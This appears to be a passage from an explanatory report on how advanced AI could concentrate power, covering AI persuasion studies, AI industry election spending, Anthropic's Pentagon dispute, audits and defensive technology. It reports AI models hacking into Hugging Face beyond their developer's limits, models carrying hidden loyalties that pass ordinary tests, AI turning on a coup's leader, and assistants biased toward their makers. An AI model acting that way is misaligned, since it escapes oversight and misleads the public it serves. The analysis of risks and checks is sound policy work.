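Companies and governments have legitimate secrets to protect, but the same secrecy can hide an attempt to gain power. Rapid change could also help such an attempt, even if nothing were hidden. If AI compressed ten years of change into one, people who last voted two years earlier would have chosen their representatives for a very different world.

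People may also come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, citizens ask their AI assistants about a merger between two AI companies. The assistants, which those companies built, argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. A company might train its assistant to do this, or the bias might develop by accident if nobody checks for it.

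The fourth way is deliberate persuasion. A company could use AI to lobby every member of a legislature, with arguments and offers of campaign help tailored to each. Hadshar says it is not yet clear how well this would work, because people may already be quite good at resisting manipulation.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, designed to give human experts a good chance of beating the AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further their views moved than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

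| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

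In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the comparison group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from writing faster. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

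The effect faded, though. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These results make it unlikely that one chatbot conversation could reliably decide an election. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a policy conversation, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people talk to AI assistants every week. A small effect could last if frequent conversations renewed it, so an assistant that people consult every day is a bigger concern than a single campaign message.

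Hackenburg and colleagues note that the benefits could go either to groups that can afford the best systems or to the companies that supply them. Even if every campaign had equal access, a supplier could decide which positions its models would argue for. But cheap, widely available AI could help a small charity compete with a rich lobby.

### Reasons to doubt an AI-enabled coup

Mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. This is partly because officers in a democracy expect one another to refuse, so the record is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about a country with an automated army. The record is also less reassuring about democratic backsliding, which happens in democracies much more often than coups do.

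Powerful people would also resist. Judges, generals, billionaires and party leaders would all lose from someone else's takeover, and most have lawyers, money or followers to fight it with. But they would have to recognize the attempt early and act together, and some might join the likely winner.

Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about handing weapons over to AI, but fears that a war or an arms race would rush them. An army that kept human soldiers in most units would keep much of its existing protection against a coup, unless a few automated units were enough to carry one out and the rest stood aside.

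Plotters would have to trust the AI with their lives, since it might report them or take power for itself. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, so even a leading developer can't count on its own systems to stay within the limits it sets. That risk should deter careful plotters while AI is visibly unreliable, but not if their own systems seem loyal. Forethought points out that such a coup might succeed briefly before the AI turned on the coup's leader.

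AI might also never become good enough at strategy or persuasion to give anyone a decisive advantage. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so estimates of the danger rest on arguments about future systems.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors are already trying to influence politics by legal means. Two networks of political funds spent more than $110 million on the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, whose backers include investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules.

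| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The group's clearest result came in a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other state politicians could see that backing AI rules might draw similar spending against them. The industry-backed groups aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

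Much of the spending failed. The network put over $4.1 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that usually votes Republican. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Democrats did well across the country, so AI alone doesn't explain these defeats. But two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the industry's funds had changed tactics before election day because of a backlash in both parties.

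Money may be more effective at stopping laws than at winning elections. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman stressed that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that opposes regulation therefore needs far fewer allies than one that supports it. However, spending money to elect a politician does not guarantee that they will support the funders' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

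In these elections, people used AI fortunes to buy influence, and rival companies and voters pushed back. This is not evidence that anyone is planning to seize power. But the opposition may not last, because both networks depend largely on money from the technology industry, and the companies that supply it could one day agree on what they want.

In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he said had happened almost by accident (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In an essay the month before, he warned of fortunes in the trillions of dollars and the political influence they would bring. Amodei says such warnings are against his commercial interest, which makes them more credible, but one executive's unease is weak evidence about how large the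 danger is. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce their control of the company, where they hold just over half of the votes.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments and developers have also fought over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

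In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California court found that one designation was invalid and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

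The Pentagon's main concern was that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would violate its terms of use. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the concern reasonable even though nobody had shown that Anthropic meant harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public statements about AI safety, had prompted the exclusion order.

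The case exposes a weakness in Forethought's proposal for contract terms that limit how governments use AI. Forethought recommends such terms partly because a government can't change them on its own. The Pentagon didn't need to change Anthropic's terms, because it could exclude the company and turn to other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A supplier that trains its models to refuse illegal orders might now worry that officials will treat any refusal as a defect.

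None of this shows that the Pentagon intended to break the law or use AI against its political opponents. It had a fair argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide what its armed forces may do. The California ruling shows that a court could still restrain the government, at least under one of the two laws.

### Which checks could prevent a takeover?

Forethought recommends that independent auditors search AI models for hidden loyalties. They would need to examine the model itself, its training data and the code that produced it, because a disloyal model might pass ordinary tests. Companies are reluctant to share their secrets with outsiders, so internal teams might have to do the deepest checks. That is a problem if they need to investigate their own chief executive.

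It also recommends that militaries buy AI systems from several independent suppliers. If each supplier has a 10% chance of having sold systems with a hidden loyalty, a military that buys everything from one company has a 10% chance that its whole force is compromised. If it divides its purchases equally among three, the chance that most of its force is compromised falls to about 3%, but the chance that at least some of it is rises to 27%. Small forces have carried out coups, so the loyal systems would have to be ready to stop the disloyal ones. The benefit also largely disappears if all three suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products.

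Military commanders could also require several people to approve orders to large groups of robots, and engineers could build in simple off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement.

Sharing access to advanced AI would prevent a few people from having the best advice and analysis to themselves. Forethought favours making such capabilities public where wide release is safe. Where it isn't, board members, auditors and legislators from more than one party could get the same access as the AI company's executives, or at least see records of how the executives use the AI.

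80,000 Hours wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Employees already have some power. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI's staff. But that power depends on the company needing its staff, and whistleblower protection would achieve little if AI did the suspicious work and no employee saw it.

Some checks on developers already exist. New York, California and Colorado have AI laws, and companies must comply with any state law that requires audits. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord*. The accord is voluntary, so it would do least to restrain a company that decided to ignore it. Both the laws and the accord apply mainly to companies,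 so they would do little to stop a president from misusing the government's own AI.

### Could a check on companies strengthen governments?

A rule that gives officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for a company executive to seize power, but it can make it easier for a head of state to do so. For instance, a government that can inspect every model could demand early access to the best one, or press its developer to make it more obedient. Conversely, a company that can refuse government orders protects the public from an abusive president, but it also lets an unelected executive block legitimate policy.

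The conflict would be sharpest if a government merged all advanced AI development into one national project. A single project could reduce the pressure to rush and might be easier to protect from foreign spies. But it would put the best systems under one small group of officials, and any hidden loyalty in those systems could spread to everything built with them. Forethought recommends avoiding such a project unless other dangers make it necessary. In that case, it wants courts, legislative committees and preferably allied countries to oversee the project.

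Giving a trusted committee the final say over military AI would only shift the risk to the committee. If every system deferred to a supreme court, for example, the judges could stage a coup. Today's judges can't, because soldiers and officials would ignore a plainly absurd ruling. AI systems would also need some ability to ignore such rulings, without becoming so independent that nobody could control them.

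Dividing control is safer than choosing the right person to hold it. A legislature can question both the companies and the president, and the 2026 elections may have given Congress more reason to do so. According to Miller and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas to technology executives after Democrats won the House. Subpoenas can produce documents and testimony, but legislators will also need staff who understand AI systems well enough to recognise a misleading answer.

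## Could cheap defensive technology keep power spread out?

Courts, auditors and elections restrain powerful people only while enough others are willing to enforce the rules. Asymmetric defence technology, which lets a weaker party resist a stronger one while spending far less than the attacker, might work without that enforcement. If advanced AI produced enough of it, small countries and ordinary people might stay free even when someone else had much more money and better machines.

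### Do cheap weapons make people free?

In October 1945, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the price of an age's most important weapon shapes its politics. Tanks, battleships and bombers help the strong because only a rich industrial state can build them. Almost any country could make muskets, and rebels could easily smuggle the rifles that replaced them. Orwell thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible, and that rifles had let Boers, Moroccans and others fight for independence, sometimes successfully.

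Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of building an atomic bomb. Orwell therefore feared a world of two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and would go on ruling everyone else.

The following decades partly fit his theory. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated world politics without fighting each other directly. Soviet tanks crushed a 1956 uprising by Hungarians armed with rifles and petrol bombs. But Algerians with mostly light weapons won independence in 1962 from France, which had tanks, bombers and, by then, its own atomic bomb. By 2005, half the world's population lived in democracies, though the most powerful weapons were as expensive as ever.

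Cheap weapons have not reliably brought freedom. Warlords and dictators' soldiers have used the AK-47, as well as independence movements. Cheap weapons make it easier to resist a government or an empire, but they don't determine what the winners do afterwards.

Orwell allowed for exceptions, and said that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody can counter it. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* (Durland, 2024) gives the example of torpedo boats. Some French naval thinkers of the late 19th century expected these small, cheap boats to end the dominance of Britain's large warships. Navies responded with torpedo nets, fast-firing guns and small, fast destroyers, and the large ships remained useful.

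### What would a counterweight need?

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of defence. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage. A small country can then refuse a larger one's demands. If the ratio were 1 to 3, the small country would need a powerful protector, who could ask for obedience in return.

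*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for other things, including how much damage attacks do and how tempting they are. These can change in different directions. For example, drones may make it harder for an army to capture a city but easier to destroy the city's power stations.

To keep power spread out, a defensive technology has to meet five conditions:

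- The weaker side can afford as much of it as it needs.
- It protects people much better than it harms them.
- Many people or countries can get it, including those the strongest side dislikes.
- They can make, run and repair it without the strongest side's chips, AI models or spare parts.
- It still works when the strongest side has it too.

Encryption comes close to meeting all five. A cheap phone can scramble a message with a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If all the world's computers could test 10^21 keys a second, trying every one would take about 11 billion years. Having encryption doesn't help a government read other people's messages. But the government can still hack or seize the phone, or jail its owner for refusing to unlock it.

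### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether cheap weapons can protect a weaker country. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller drones that explode on impact. Most of the prices below come from Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), but the higher price for the Shahed comes from *Шахед*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

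| Weapon | Cost of one |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 to $5,000 |
| Shahed attack drone | $35,000 to $50,000 or more |
| NASAMS air defence missile | Just over $1 million |
| Patriot air defence missile | Over $3 million |

Shooting down a $35,000 drone with a Patriot missile costs about 85 times as much as the drone. With interceptor drones, the defender spends less than the attacker. At $5,000 each and the 60% success rate that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has claimed, they cost about $8,300 for each drone shot down.

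That may be too optimistic. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said interceptors flew about 6,300 times in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four flights. The two success rates may be measured differently. For example, only one may count a flight that finds no target as a failure. But even if every flight used up a $5,000 interceptor, destroying a drone would cost about $21,000. That is less than the price of a Shahed, but far more than the price of the foam and plywood decoys that make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks.

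Russia also has to pay for the drones that miss or get shot down. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it hits, compared with around $1 million for its most cost-effective missile. UNIAN reports that Russia launched 8,150 drones in May 2026 and Ukraine shot down 92% of them, which means Russia launched about 12 drones for each one that Ukraine didn't shoot down. If all had been Shaheds at the prices in the table, Russia would have spent $420,000 to $600,000 for each drone that wasn't shot down, but the true cost was lower because many were decoys.

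Attacks this large still do a lot of damage even when most of the drones are intercepted. More than 600 drones got through Ukraine's defences that month. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* finds that Russia has often accepted losses of more than 75% to wear those defences down.

Russia then built faster drones. Its new jet-powered models reach 650 km/h, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), while an ordinary Shahed cruises at 150 to 170 km/h. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was stopping just over half of the jet drones by September. Zelensky says Russian documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

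Stopping a jet drone costs Ukraine between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on what it uses (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*). A member of the Ukrainian parliament told NV that engineers can design interceptors fast enough to catch the jets, but that mass-producing them cheaply is a major hurdle. The advantage Ukraine had gained by spring was much weaker by autumn.

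Comparing the prices of single weapons also leaves out the attacks that air defence prevents. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, countries buy long-range air-defence missiles mainly to keep enemy aircraft away. Without Patriots, Russian bombers might fly over Ukraine's cities, and small interceptors could not stop them. A poorer country may therefore still need some expensive weapons, and allies willing to supply them.

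Ukraine has resisted Russia, a much richer country, for more than four years. According to Just Security, an online journal, Ukraine spends less than half as much as Russia on its armed forces but makes six to nine times as many drones per person of working age. Cheap weapons have helped it stay independent, but military spending still takes up an estimated 40% of its national income, compared with 7.5% in Russia.

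### Why mass production may favour the richer side

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why numbers matter so much in battles where each side can aim at the other. If x and y are the numbers of fighters on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one fighter on each side destroys enemies, then

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

Under Lanchester's square law, the side with the larger value of quality times numbers squared wins. If the two sides have x and y units of quality a and b, the first side wins when ax² is greater than by². Doubling a force's numbers has the same effect as quadrupling its quality, because the force destroys enemies twice as fast and each of its members faces half as much enemy fire.

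If 2,000 drones fought 1,000 equally good ones in this way, the larger force would destroy the smaller and still have about 1,730 left. Rich countries can buy cheap drones too. If one country had twice its rival's budget, and its larger factories made each drone 20% cheaper, it could buy 2.5 times as many, and its rival's drones would have to be more than six times as good to compensate.

In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) notes that Ukraine, the world's 57th largest economy, can make four million drones a year, and asks what would happen if China mass-produced them for war. China already makes many of the parts in other countries' drones, so some of its opponents would depend on it for supplies. If robots could build more robot factories, whoever started with the most would extend their lead.

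Rich countries have been slow to use this advantage. Davis, a US Army colonel, describes the US Navy using interceptors that cost more than $15 million each against Houthi drones from Yemen that cost at most $20,000. But in March 2026 the Pentagon wanted to buy Ukraine's cheap interceptors, according to *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026). The weaker side's lead may last only until the stronger side starts buying cheap defenses too.

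Davis also argues that the square law doesn't describe most drone fighting, because it assumes continuous gunfire, while drones and missiles arrive in salvos that a defender can intercept. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a different model for salvos. In his model, if a large warship can shoot down eight missiles at once and two hits will sink it, eight small boats firing one missile each do no damage, but ten boats can sink it before it fires at them. A scattered force can therefore beat a stronger one by finding it and firing first.

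On a battlefield full of drones, troops who gather in one place are easy to find and kill. Davis thinks armies will have to stay scattered until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, then gather quickly to take their objective. Defenders face the same problem, but drones could still make conquest harder for a large army, because occupying a country means keeping soldiers in known places for years.

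### Would autonomous drones favour rebels or governments?

Drones that find and attack targets without a pilot would make large swarms easier to use. Durland considers whether such drones would help insurgents or the American forces fighting them in 2035, and finds plausible arguments both ways.

Insurgents present fewer obvious targets than a government does, and they may tolerate mistakes that a democracy would not. They would also benefit if extra drones brought diminishing returns, so that spending ten times as much made a government much less than ten times as effective.

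A rich government would probably gain more from surveillance. Its drones could watch roads for smuggled parts and follow suspects, and watching the wrong person matters less than shooting the wrong person. It could also risk fewer soldiers and so keep fighting for longer. If stopping a drone swarm required large machines such as vehicle-mounted lasers, insurgents would struggle to hide them.

Durland makes no forecast because too much depends on how reliable the drones become and who can get the parts. The surveillance argument seems especially important for people resisting their own government, which already controls the roads, phone networks and police records. If it can identify rebels before they have gathered many weapons, cheap drones won't help them much. Automated forces would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse to fire. So drones look more promising for defending countries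 than for protecting citizens from their own government.

### What happens when both sides spend more?

AI could give attackers and defenders far more of the tools they already have, such as drones and software for finding security flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this can change which side has the advantage, even if both increase their efforts equally.

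They give the example of the Maginot Line, fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line didn't cover the border with Belgium, and the German army went through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and the extra German troops would have had no easy way around.

Software has gaps too. Suppose a program has N security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker can expect to have

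A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, more searching helps the attacker at first because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who runs out of flaws to fix. Using similar tools also helps the defender, because both sides are then likely to find the same flaws. But the defender never runs out of flaws to fix if programmers add new ones faster than anyone can find the old ones.

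A defender who starts first can avoid much of the dangerous period. If the defender had fixed 90 of the original 100 flaws before an attacker found 50 of them, only five of the attacker's 50 would still work. Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its model early to search for flaws.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. A published repair can increase the risk to people who delay installing it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's $1,000 test attacks on Firefox relied on published repairs in this way. When discussing organisations that lag behind on security, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that more investment favours defenders only if they actually invest. A large bank probably will, but a small hospital may not have anyone to install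 the updates.

Unlike encryption, cyber defence also depends on the leading AI companies. Organisations without early access to the best models may have to wait for open-weight ones to catch up, and attackers get those at the same time.

### Buterin's programme for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should deliberately speed up protective technologies. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means developing protective technology faster than destructive technology, and "decentralised" means doing so without giving more power to a central authority.

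In *d/acc*, his update a year later, Buterin (2025) explains why he thinks these two aims belong together. He argues that communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, but that where it is hard, people face constant danger until someone strong offers protection and stays in charge. He also doesn't want safety to depend on good people running the government or the best AI.

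His programme covers physical security, disease, computer security and the reliability of information. In one of his examples, a new virus appears in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices can detect the virus within a day of its identification, and modern hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from free instructions. About 60% of people follow simple advice, such as wearing a mask when their device beeps, and the outbreak ends without compulsory lockdowns.

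Several moderate protections can together make an outbreak shrink. If each infected person would normally infect 2.4 others, and filtered air halved that to 1.2, masks and staying at home would need to prevent only a quarter of the remaining infections to bring the number below one, to 0.9. An air filter meets the conditions for a counterweight better than a drone does, because nobody can use it to attack a neighbour.

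However, most of Buterin's programme would protect people's freedom indirectly, by removing emergencies that governments could use to justify new powers. Clean air, for example, wouldn't stop a president from jailing opponents. Private messaging and tools for checking information would help more directly. Many of these technologies are also hard to sell at a profit because they protect people who don't pay for them, as an air filter does for everyone in a room. Governments or donors might therefore have to fund them.

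The criticism that Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who thought AI might surpass people within a few years, before the world could finish installing defenses such as air filters. He replied that governments could hold people legally liable for the harm AI causes, starting with its users but also including the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would also consider liability for the owners of equipment that a rogue AI took over, which would give businesses a reason to secure their computers.

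### Would nuclear weapons still protect weaker countries?

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one if some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. It only has to threaten more damage than the stronger country will accept, even if it would lose the war. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely attack it. A country that fell far behind in AI might use the same threat to avoid conquest.

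AI could weaken that protection by making hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, or by improving missile defences. The effect depends heavily on how many missiles the rival has. Suppose a leading country could destroy 90% of its rival's missiles before launch and shoot down 80% of the rest, so that each missile had a 2% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one got through would be 33% if the rival had 20 missiles and 98% if it had 200.

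Even a one in three chance of losing a city would deter most governments. But the calculation treats the missiles' chances as independent, and a breakthrough in finding submarines could expose them all at once. A country that feared this might also keep its forces ready to launch at short notice or strike first, which would make everyone less safe.

There are good reasons to think deterrence would last. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missile attacks, defenders can fill gaps in a wall but seem unable to fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, then on average two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100. More spending by both sides therefore favours attack, which here helps the country that wants to retaliate. That country could also add decoys or smuggle a bomb into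 a port in a shipping container. Davis expects bad weather, jamming and deception to prevent anyone from seeing everything on a battlefield.

A lead of a few months in AI is unlikely to make a large nuclear arsenal useless, though the smallest arsenals are less secure. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and those weapons do little to protect citizens from their own rulers. North Korea's bombs help its government deter the United States, but North Koreans have no comparable way to restrain that government. Deterrence also would not stop a leading country's economy from growing far larger than everyone else's.

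### Could a power to destroy give people a say?

Some historians and economists think ordinary people gained the vote because industry needed them. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power by being "sufficient for destruction", or able to do serious damage, even if nobody needs their work. They hope people could keep enough of this power to demand a say in laws and how wealth is divided, but not enough to devastate the world.

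They recognise the danger, and give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. It is hard to think of a technology that would give millions of people enough destructive power to bargain with, but no more than that.

The danger of a catastrophic attack grows with the number of people who could carry one out. If a million people could each release a deadly virus, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did that year would be 63%. With ten such people, it would be 0.001%. Orwell wrote in 1945 that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

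A strike is a much safer threat than releasing a virus. It works only if many people agree, it does limited harm, and the strikers can end it when they get what they want. One angry person can release a virus, and nobody can take it back. The virus may also kill other workers while the rich shelter in safety, so it is a poor tool for bargaining with them.

A commenter on the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* more strongly defends the idea that many people should be able to pose a threat. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political influence when guns let a peasant kill a knight, and that being useful was not enough, since enslaved miners were useful too. The commenter doubts that a small group could ever defeat a state, but thinks it would be good if such a group could hurt one.

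Slavery does show that rulers can exploit people they need. But the argument depends on weapons, such as guns, that can hurt the powerful without causing a catastrophe. A virus that could kill millions would not meet that condition, and fear of it would give governments a strong reason to watch everyone.

### Would preventing disaster require concentrated control?

The post that the commenter was answering gives a security argument for concentrated control. Its author expects advanced AI to make some weapons cheap, extremely destructive and almost impossible to defend against. An attacker needs only one weapon that works, so a defender has to prepare for all of them. An attacker could also release two pandemics at once. The author concludes that the only solution is to stop people from getting these weapons, and expects the American and Chinese governments to do this by controlling the most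 advanced AI.

Falling costs make the argument more urgent. If the cost of training a model to a given standard kept halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion now would cost about $5.5 million in five years and $30,000 in ten. A government could monitor the few companies able to spend $1 billion on a model, but it would have to monitor almost everybody to stop anyone with $30,000 from training one.

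A better model may not be enough for defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a strong model for predicting how proteins behave, which might not find cures for poisons designed by a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The case for central control is strongest in biosecurity and much weaker for drones, which other drones can stop, and for software, which people can repair.

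The post's author thinks most people might do well under such control. Once AI had made everyone's needs cheap to meet, a few generous rulers could pay for them and protect the arrangement by threatening their less generous colleagues with the same weapons. The commenter replies that many people also enjoy having power over others, and that comfort doesn't last for those who can't defend it. The reply is persuasive because ordinary people would have no way to object if the generous rulers died, lost power or changed their minds.

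Narrow controls can limit dangerous weapons. A government can require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences without taking over the companies that make chatbots. International inspectors check nuclear sites without running the countries they visit. Such controls leave more power with everyone else than controlling everything would, but they work only if there are few dangerous weapons and each depends on something inspectors can find.

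Buterin would accept a limited form of central control if liability proved too weak. The machines in large AI data centres would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all gave permission every week. In an emergency, withholding permission could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two without affecting home computers. Permission would cover all of these machines or none, so the three bodies could not favour one country or company.

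This design reduces the temptation to abuse the system because a pause would give nobody more computing power, but any one of the bodies could still threaten a shutdown to get something else it wanted. Governments would also have to include their own militaries in the system. Buterin warns that governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superhuman AI.

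## Could voters still tax and share the gains if their work were not needed?

If machines did all the work, a democracy could still tax the machines' owners and divide the money among everyone. This would require a government that kept counting people's votes, and courts and officials that enforced the result, but voters would not need weapons or jobs. Whether a government would keep doing this depends partly on why governments began listening to ordinary people.

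### Did people get the vote because they were needed?

For most of the 5,000 years since the first states appeared, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two centuries, at about the same time as industry. *Is Democracy a Fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) summarises an influential explanation by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that the rich resist democracy because the majority may vote to take their wealth, but that industry weakened this resistance.

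Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landlords did. A landlord's estate is easy to divide among the people who farm it, and he can't threaten to take it abroad. A car factory is worth much less in pieces, and its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from some of the things voters wanted, such as schools, because they needed educated workers.

Refusing people the vote also became more dangerous. Workers lived close together in cities, where they could organise, and trouble in one industry could stop many others. Governments needed mass armies, so conscripts could demand concessions before they would fight.

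Garfinkel infers that automation could undo most of this. Owners would lose nothing from a strike if machines did the work, and riots would be much less frightening if machines also policed the streets. The rich would also have more to lose from democracy, because many people might live on welfare payments, everyone could see that fortunes had nothing to do with effort, and a majority could take wealth without disrupting production.

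He thought there was about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A reader suggested staying closer to 50–50 until someone had counted how often centuries-long trends reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe both faded after a few centuries, but Christianity has lasted almost 2,000 years.

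The theory has clear exceptions. Germany was highly industrialised when it became a dictatorship in 1933, and most Indians were farmers when India became a democracy. Garfinkel accepts that the theory leaves out culture and can't explain many cases on its own.

It is also mainly a theory of why rulers gave people the vote. Taking the vote away is harder than refusing to grant it, because judges, officials and voters can defend a right that already exists. But *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that modern democracy has depended on unusual conditions that may not last.

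### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and his colleagues described how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Because companies and governments compete, each has a reason to hand a decision to AI whenever AI makes it better. People then matter less as workers, as makers of culture and as the staff and taxpayers of the state. These losses can reinforce one another. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and could use AI to influence their opinions, making it harder for them to organise.

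Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies would gain little by investing in people if AI brought in the money. Governments now build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies pay high salaries because a rival might otherwise hire their staff.

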